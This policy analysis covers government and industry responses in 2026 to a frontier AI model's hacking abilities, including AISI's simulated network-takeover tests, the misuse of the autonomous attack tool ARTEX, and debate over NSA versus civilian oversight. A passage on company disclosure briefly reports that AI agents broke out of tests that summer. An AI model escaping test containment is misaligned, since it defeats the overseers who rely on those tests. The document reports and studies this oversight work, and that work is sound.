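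The NCSC added that "technical surprise is likely". It was right, but the warning was too general for a hospital to do much with. The British register of January 2025 listed AI as a chronic risk, and the American threat assessment of March 2026 treated it mainly as something that strengthens hostile states and groups.

AISI had more precise evidence that AI hacking ability was advancing faster. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its internal estimate was 4.7 months. At the first rate, tasks get 2.8 times longer in a year, and at the second, 5.9 times. AISI published the February figure in May, after Mythos had exceeded the trend. It works with the NCSC and may have shared the estimate privately, but companies that rely on public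 advice didn't have it until then.

### From the announcement to the July register

The public first learned of the model on 26 March, through an accidental data leak. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was already testing it with selected customers. According to The Hill, Anthropic briefed senior American officials before the external release on how the model could help attackers and defenders. Horizon noted that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models.

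On 7 April Anthropic explained its decision in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. It had also found a flaw in a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

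Anthropic gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. No hospital or water company was among the 11. Starting with these organisations was reasonable because one fix from Microsoft can protect thousands of hospitals, though only if they install it.

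Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met Wall Street leaders at the Treasury that same day. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry event. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the discussion. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). There are far too many hospitals and water companies for officials to gather their leaders in one room, as a treasury secretary can with the heads of the largest American banks.

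About a week later AISI published its first test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also had it try to take over a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the task, succeeding in three of ten attempts. British ministers used AISI's findings in their open letter to business leaders that month.

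CISA was less well placed to advise power companies and hospitals because it could not try Mythos itself. Anthropic had briefed the agency, but two weeks after the announcement CISA still had no access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The NSA was using Mythos, even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and CAISI was reportedly testing it.

Restricting access to Mythos also protected people less than it appeared to. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had been using the model continuously since its release, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies could probably use the model, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

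On 2 June, President Trump signed the order that gave agencies deadlines for defensive work and created the voluntary review of new models. The same day, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants and said that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Someone still had to repair each flaw, and every user then had to install the repair.

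The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued its warning on 22 June. The heads of six cyber security agencies signed the text, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They expected frontier models to exceed what industry was prepared for and to transform attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." This went less far than Regan's headline, which described AI breaching government and business defences within months. The agencies named no model and gave no probabilities. They also conceded that their advice, such as installing updates faster and replacing unsupported systems, was not new.

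The British government published its new National Risk Register on 14 July, with several new entries for cyber attacks. Darren Jones, a senior minister, said AI gave criminals new ways to carry out cyber attacks, according to Defence Online. It is unclear whether Mythos influenced any entry. Officials had probably started preparing some of them before April.

### How large was the jump?

The best public review of the evidence is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026). It separates two steps an attacker needs, finding a flaw and exploiting it (writing code that uses the flaw to break in).

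Epoch AI combined about 15 exploitation tests into one index and found Mythos roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was about three months ahead, so at the low end of its interval Mythos would have been about level with it.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 well-known organisations, records of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations had just received a new model and a lot of free computing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same amount of computing. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos. One described a real but minor flaw, and the other four were mistaken. Epoch AI concluded that earlier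 models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly improved on them by making fewer false reports and was better at identifying which flaws were serious.

If Mythos mainly made flaws easier to exploit, rather than easier to find, attackers will need less time and skill to use known flaws that nobody has fixed. For officials planning a response, those flaws would be a more urgent problem than a wave of unknown ones.

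AISI published its second set of results on 13 May, as reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). A newer version of Mythos took over the company network in six of ten attempts, up from three, though with so few attempts the rise could easily be chance. It also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts, where the earlier version had failed. GPT-5.5 took over the first network in three of ten attempts, so within five weeks a second company's model had matched the result that made Mythos famous.

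AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. The simulated networks in its tests had no defenders, and Mythos started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

Senator Mark Warner gave a more alarming account at a hearing on 11 June. He said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had described Mythos breaking into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explained that Warner was arguing for compulsory testing before release, and that social media users then repeated the remark without its context. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* described the break-in as a controlled exercise. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*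 reported that no government agency had publicly confirmed the account and that nobody had disclosed which systems were involved.

If Warner's account is accurate, it fills the gap in AISI's tests, since classified systems ought to be well defended. But the account is second-hand, and its meaning depends on details that are not public. A model that starts inside a network, with the defenders told to stand back, has a much easier task than one that must break in from the internet unnoticed. A careful assessor would ask the NSA for the results rather than raise a score because of the remark.

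That month the US government, acting on its own view of the danger, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using a new Anthropic model. The company said that to comply it would have to suspend access for all customers. Those customers presumably included people using the models for defence.

### The attacks of the autumn

AISI later estimated that open models trailed the best commercial ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. A gap of that length, counted from 7 April, meant defenders could expect open models to match Mythos between August and November.

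Attacks did rise in those months, but mostly because of ARTEX, an open-source penetration testing tool released in July. A human operator sets a goal, and the software splits it into steps, runs hacking tools and uses the results to choose its next step, against many targets at once. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers adopted it within weeks, and that the FBI traced its misuse to at least August. The code-sharing site GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. Of 8,427 ARTEX control panels that researchers found exposed online, 90% first appeared after the removal, though some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

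Microsoft said on 21 October that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The security firm CrowdStrike linked the same tool to a campaign against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The attackers planted malicious software at nine of them.

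The NCSC's public view changed quickly in November. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise with the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may be compatible, because the attacks in the second used old weaknesses rather than the newly found flaws. A company that read only the first could still have overestimated how much time it had.

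*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said AI tools gave attackers more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but no new capability. The NCSC attributed the rise to free hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. CISA likewise found attackers using the same techniques against the same flaws as before. Officials watching for an open model as good as Mythos would therefore have been watching for the wrong thing. A signpost for this risk should also track the complete kits that attackers can download.

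The autumn campaigns matched the NCSC's 2025 forecast better than the spring tests had. The NCSC had expected that criminals would repurpose penetration testing tools and that AI would strengthen existing methods of attack, and both happened. In the documented campaigns, people still chose the targets and supervised the work. AI agents had hacked real systems from start to finish during tests that summer, so the technology had advanced faster than the NCSC thought likely, but most attackers had not yet handed control to AI.

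The FBI's public warning of 5 December covered this whole class of tools. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, noted that it came weeks after widespread technology outages in the United States, most of which officials attributed to technical faults. The FBI gave no count of incidents, and CISA said only that it had responded to "numerous" ones, without separating failed attempts from break-ins. A department scoring a cyber risk needs to know whether the yearly chance of a severe attack has risen from 2% to 3% or to 10%, and it can't work that out from the words "numerous" and "marked".

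### Which responses were late?

The table counts from 7 April because the March leak revealed a more capable model but not how well it could hack. The table covers only public steps, and classified assessments may have changed much sooner.

| Step | Type | Date in 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares Mythos with selected defenders | Protection | 7 April | None; many partners had it weeks earlier |
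| Bessent and Powell meet bank chiefs | Warning | 7 April | None |
| AISI publishes its first test | Evidence | Mid-April | About a week |
| British ministers write to business leaders | Warning | April | Under a month |
| Trump's order sets defensive tasks | Protection | 2 June | 56 days |
| Five Eyes statement | Warning | 22 June | 76 days |
| New UK National Risk Register | Formal assessment | 14 July | 98 days |
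| New NCSC assessment, looking to 2028 | Formal assessment | November | About seven months |
| Next US Annual Threat Assessment | Formal assessment | Due in 2027 | Nearly nine months or more |

Formal assessments came last, and some delay was reasonable. Developers can fix a browser without a new risk score, and an assessment written in the second week of April would have relied on one company's claims and a single government test. But seven months was a long wait for the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the new assessment of where the threat is heading. Attackers had been misusing ARTEX for at least two months by the time the assessment appeared. The NCSC could have published a one-page correction to its 2025 forecast in May, using AISI's results, and finished the full assessment later.

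Warnings about actual attacks were slow too. The FBI first issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November, at least ten weeks after the misuse began and more than three weeks after Microsoft had described it publicly. The FBI probably spent some of that time investigating, and it may have warned victims privately. GAO wrote that month that the government was still not keeping pace with the threat. Dave Gerry, who runs the security company Bugcrowd, had made the same complaint in June, contrasting attackers' "machine speed" with the government's "bureaucracy speed" in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026).

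Company disclosure was the fastest channel, and it let protective work start before the public knew the model existed. It was also the least dependable, because Anthropic decided whom to tell and which organisations to help. A developer that feared a ban, or wanted to sell the model quickly, might have said nothing. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to present its model as uniquely powerful, so AISI's independent test was useful even though it came a week later and mostly confirmed the company's account.

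Hacking is also unusually well suited to a fast response. AISI had spent three years building tests for it, Britain and the United States each had an agency ready to give advice, and a software repair can go out much faster than a vaccine. Governments would have few of these advantages in responding to a sudden fall in demand for office workers. Nobody knows how many organisations would have repaired their systems without the warnings, so this one case can't show how much harm the warnings prevented.

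Direct contact between officials and industry worked well for the banks, which had a powerful minister to call them together. CISA could have done something similar for hospitals and water companies, but it was short of staff and did not have access to the model. Anthropic could have given it access on 7 April with little difficulty. The agency could then have told those organisations which repairs to make first, four months before the earliest misuse of ARTEX that the FBI has identified.

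## What is gained and lost when security agencies lead the assessment?

In the spring of 2026 the NSA was using Mythos while CISA, which advises hospitals and water companies, was still waiting for access. The body that leads an assessment strongly influences what evidence comes in, who checks it and who can read the result. Security agencies have a good claim to lead when the danger is a deliberate attack, but they may have little relevant evidence when it is a faulty medical tool or a biased benefits system.

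### The case for security agencies

Intelligence agencies can find out what a hostile group is planning, which neither a model test nor a hospital's incident log will show. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, lists classified intelligence among the US government resources that no company can replicate, along with secure computers and expertise in defending against cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction.

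The agencies also have the staff. Horizon describes the NSA as having one of the government's strongest pools of technical cyber talent. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and people to test the top models by attacking them. That is probably too strong, since CAISI tests them too, but CAISI is much smaller. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The NSA's expertise is mainly in cyber security, so for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons the government would rely more on the Energy Department's laboratories.

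A company that hands over an unreleased model also has to trust the recipient to keep it secure. The June order couples the government's access with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider leaks. The companion memorandum has the NSA help willing companies vet staff, secure their data centres and stop rivals from copying a model by training on its answers. This help gives those companies a reason to keep talking to the agency.

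*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary testing programme, so it is unclear how many do. Agencies can also lose access to models for reasons unrelated to secure handling. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer Anthropic model after the White House imposed limits, according to the headline of *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

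### The case for civilian bodies

A civilian body can publish its methods more easily than a security agency can. When AISI reported that Mythos had taken over a simulated company network, it also disclosed that the network had no defenders, so a hospital's security manager could see that the result did not apply directly to a well-guarded system. If the NSA designates a model as "covered" using a classified benchmark, the same manager would not know what threshold the model had crossed.

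Outsiders can also catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. If the agency set its threshold too high, a dangerous model could miss the extra review, and nobody outside the agency would know about the mistake.

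Jake Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants safety benchmarks to be public and interpretable. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), he argues that AI is improving faster than people's capacity to check it. To keep developers and hackers from learning the tests in advance, evaluators could publish old questions and the marking scheme but keep the next test secret, as many examination boards do.

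Health officials and labour economists bring other advantages. They look for harms that have no attacker behind them, and they deal every day with the people who would have to respond. Most of those people have no security clearance, so a hospital's engineers, for example, may be unable to read a classified warning about the hospital's software.

### The NSA or CAISI?

The order of 2 June 2026 gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role in building the benchmark. A proposal OpenAI published the same day would make CAISI the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. Under the proposal, Congress would make the centre permanent and fund it properly. Security agencies would lend it people and data, and it would have access to classified computers. Once it had enough capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release.

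The plan is stricter than the order, which makes every review voluntary. It is also broader, because CAISI would look at biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up its own development, while the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. But the plan suits OpenAI in several ways. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, which might happen often on a budget of $10 million a year, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

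*In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right". Another executive, Chris Lehane, said the company would still press Trump to give CAISI the job. He cited CAISI's sophisticated testing and its close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic, and worried that companies would not know how much scrutiny to expect from the NSA. CAISI's relationship with the two companies weakens the argument that companies will trust only a security agency with their secrets, but it could also make CAISI less willing to publish an awkward result.

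The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, strongly agreed with OpenAI that CAISI should be responsible and that the government should avoid concentrating power in the NSA.

CAISI then became less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order. At the end of June, Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser about the reported pause. NIST does list later CAISI items about two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. If the pause applied mainly to American models, a hospital could read its government's findings on a Chinese model but not on the American one it was more likely to buy.

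By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent head. ABC News cited two former officials who said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics would alter or mute its findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money. The account rests on unnamed sources, but it shows why putting a civilian agency in charge does not guarantee independence, since a political appointee can suppress the agency's reports just as a spy agency can classify its own.

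The testing framework is still secret. In September, the administration agreed to a deal with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The renaming of the British institute

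In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute but kept it in a civilian department. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), the technology secretary's statement to Parliament, presented the new name as a more accurate description of priorities the team had always had, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the NCSC, and would set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

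Kyle said that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the department dealt with these subjects elsewhere. His examples were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and work on AI assurance, or ways to check that systems are safe and reliable. Neither is an obvious equivalent of a government laboratory that tests frontier models.

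Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, gave a mixed response. Khlaaf welcomed signs that the institute might investigate the dangers of using frontier models in defence, such as the models' security flaws and the chance of an enemy extracting sensitive training data. But Khlaaf worried that piecemeal or superficial checks made in the name of security would give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready", and wanted independent evaluation, insulated from the industry partnerships that Kyle had described as a strength.

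AISI's public record since then gives some support to the government. It has warned about models' safeguards and disclosed the incident in its own tests, neither of which looks like an endorsement of the industry. But the warnings and the disclosure mostly concern cyber attacks and loss of control, so they provide little evidence about Khlaaf's specific fear about military use. AISI also still needs companies' cooperation to see models before release.

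If Kyle was right about the institute's priorities, research on bias had never been central to its work, so the new name did not remove it. The new name did make it less likely that anyone would add the subject later. Kyle's defence also relied on one department handling both kinds of work. Since July 2026, AISI has been in the Cabinet Office and DSIT no longer exists, so ministers would need to say again who looks for bias in frontier models.

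### Parliament's complaint about secrecy

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, examined how the British government had written its 2025 strategy. In March 2026 it told ministers to "avoid being unduly opaque" about security challenges. It accepted that ministers had to keep sensitive information from adversaries and avoid causing alarm, and that they might have good reasons not to publish timetables.

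Its main example was an audit of Britain's relationship with China, which the government completed in June 2025 and did not publish. The foreign secretary said releasing most of the detail would damage the national interest. Chris Patten, the last British governor of Hong Kong, told the committee that the secrecy would not help local councils, universities and technology firms coordinate their dealings with China. AI assessments face the same problem, since many of the organisations that have to act on them are outside central government.

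Witnesses also complained about limited outside consultation. Rethinking Security, a network of peace and human rights groups, said that outside engagement consisted of a few round tables with experts from think tanks and universities. The trade body techUK said there was too little formal contact with the technology industry. A strategy written this way can still describe hostile states well, but it is more likely to miss civilian dependencies, such as many hospitals relying on one company's software.

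In its reply, published by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy in June 2026, the government said it had consulted widely, partly through the separate reviews that fed into the strategy. It described its approach to risk as "transparent by default" and cited as evidence the National Risk Register, for which officials declassify most of the secret assessment. It offered to update the committee on progress in public sessions and, where appropriate, in confidential ones.

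This is a fair defence of the register, which tells the public far more than anything comparable in the United States. The defence is weaker for AI, because the broadest British list of AI risks was DSIT's unpublished one. The committee had also asked for a public list of the ministers responsible for each commitment. The government replied that it had assigned lead departments internally, but did not agree to publish the names. DSIT declined the committee's request to send a minister for questioning.

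### Combining secret and open evidence

Governments can give some outsiders access to classified information. Trump's June memorandum calls for an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", a vetted pool of outside AI experts. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the NSA's evaluation standards. These centres have secure buildings and do not depend on AI companies for money, but they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Both ideas would bring in mostly technical people, so a government would also need to give security clearances to some hospital managers and water engineers.

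Officials can also write a public version that keeps the conclusion and the advice but removes the source. It should state the likelihood of an event separately from the assessors' confidence in that estimate. A water company that reads "likely, with low confidence" would then know that one new report could change the estimate, and it would have a better reason to buy equipment if the confidence were high.

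An agency could go further and publish how much its secret evidence changed the estimate. Suppose that open evidence suggests a 10% chance that a criminal group could use a new model to stop a water company's pumps. The agency also has a secret report, and it thinks such a report would be four times as likely to appear if the group had this ability than if it did not. The new estimate is:

(0.10 × 4) ÷ (0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 31%

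If the agency published only the factor of four, an engineer who knew that a particular company's pumps were on a separate network could start from 2% instead and get about 7.5%. The engineer would have used the intelligence without seeing it. The method fails if the secret report partly repeats the open evidence. For example, if the agency's source had only read AISI's published test, the engineer would count the same fact twice.

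A challenge panel could check for this if some of its members see both kinds of evidence and do not work for the agency. Britain's panels already have independent chairs. It would help if they also published how often they changed a score and whether anyone disagreed. This would let Parliament see whether a panel questions the scores or merely approves them, without revealing any sources.

### Evidence held by companies

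Some of the most useful evidence is held outside government. Anthropic gave METR wide access for its November 2026 review, but the published version was redacted, so readers had to judge it without the missing material, much as they would a declassified intelligence report.

METR could at least tell readers how much was missing, and agencies could do the same. A public risk assessment could state whether the secret evidence makes a danger look larger than the open evidence does, smaller, or about the same. Readers of the British register cannot currently tell whether an entry is short because the risk is small or because much was deleted.

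Companies are less forthcoming about failures. After AI agents broke out of tests in the summer, dozens of members of Congress sent OpenAI and Anthropic a letter on 10 August asking for more information, which the companies were not obliged to provide. Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says that both companies sent some information but that neither met the standard the members had asked for. Casar, a Democrat, was judging responses to his own request, and the companies may have had security reasons for leaving things out.

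A security agency might get more information from AI companies because it can promise secrecy. The public would then probably get less, since a company would have satisfied the government without publishing anything. OpenAI's proposal would partly address this by requiring companies to report critical incidents and to undergo periodic examinations by outside assessors certified by CAISI. The findings would go to a civilian body that could tell hospitals and banks what they needed to know.

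### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Encryption is the mathematics that keeps bank payments, medical records and private messages secret. Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on problems whose solutions could help break it. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

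The request became public in early December, when the *New York Times* reported it. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said these weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

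In some respects, security leadership worked here as its supporters hope. The companies took a dangerous discovery to people who could understand it, and nobody leaked it for months. The NSA then issued a public warning, sooner than the companies had expected, and followed it with specific guidance. VandeHei calls the episode smart and proactive. The companies also told CAISI, which suggests they would have trusted a civilian body with the same secret.

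The NSA has a conflict of interest, however. It protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness that few people know about is useful to it. A pause in company research would protect the public from thieves, but it would also keep such weaknesses known to few people. Nothing public suggests that this second effect motivated the request, but outsiders cannot rule it out while the agency will not confirm the request. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies.

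Secrecy also used up time that civilian organisations needed. Suppose a hospital takes 24 months to replace its old encryption, and attackers will be able to break that encryption 26 months after the companies first told the government. If the hospital is warned at once, it finishes two months early, but a five-month delay in the warning makes it three months late. Attackers can also copy encrypted records now and read them once they can break the encryption, so each month of delay can expose more medical records that should stay private for decades.

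The NSA could perhaps have given the advice without revealing the secret. Governments were already urging organisations to adopt the newer encryption because of quantum computers, so officials could have pressed hospitals and banks to hurry in the summer without mentioning AI. A real objection is that a sudden rush might have made foreign agencies suspicious. Someone from the health service or the banks could have explained what harm the delay would do, but there is no public sign that anyone asked them.

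VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, in what resembles a "secret regulatory regime". By its own terms, the order creates no compulsory licence. If the report is right, companies face something close to a compulsory licence without published rules, and users cannot learn why a model was held back or whether a similar one is already on sale.

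### Which harms drop out

| Who leads | What can drop out | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agencies | Bias and discrimination | Kyle said that AISI's work did not centre on them | Firm that AISI had other priorities; weak that the new name caused this |
| Security agencies | Harm to patients and workers | The June order gives the US health and labour departments no task | Firm, but for one order written after a cyber shock |
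| Security agencies | Their own misuse of AI | British agencies use it in secret and are exempt from many rules | Fairly firm on secrecy; the amount of harm is unknown |
| Civilian bodies | Deliberate attacks | The British health department left out the scenario in which attackers have the advantage | One exercise, with no security body named among those consulted |
| Civilian bodies | Criminals' use of AI against organisations that do not use it | Ireland's assessment omits it | Firm, but the assessment was only meant to cover the adoption of AI |
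| Companies | Their own failures and fastest progress | METR's account of redactions; Casar's complaint | Firm that evidence is missing; unclear what it would show |

The row on the agencies' own use of AI comes from Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026. The group campaigns against surveillance and had to piece together its account from leaked documents, procurement requests and public statements. It concludes that British agencies appear to use AI to map relationships, track movement and identify targets. An agency that led the national assessment would be poorly placed to list its own use of AI as a risk, even if its staff were honest. A civilian lead might also fail to list it without the clearance to find out what the agency was doing.

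None of these cases isolates the effect of who leads the assessment. The American intelligence agencies said almost nothing about disinformation in 2026, after a change of president, but had discussed it openly two years before. The Dutch security services, writing without the civilian institutes, still covered economic and ecological harm in their 2024 analysis of AI because they worked through a fixed list of national interests. A government that gave its security agencies a similar list, including patient safety and fair treatment, might lose less by letting them lead.
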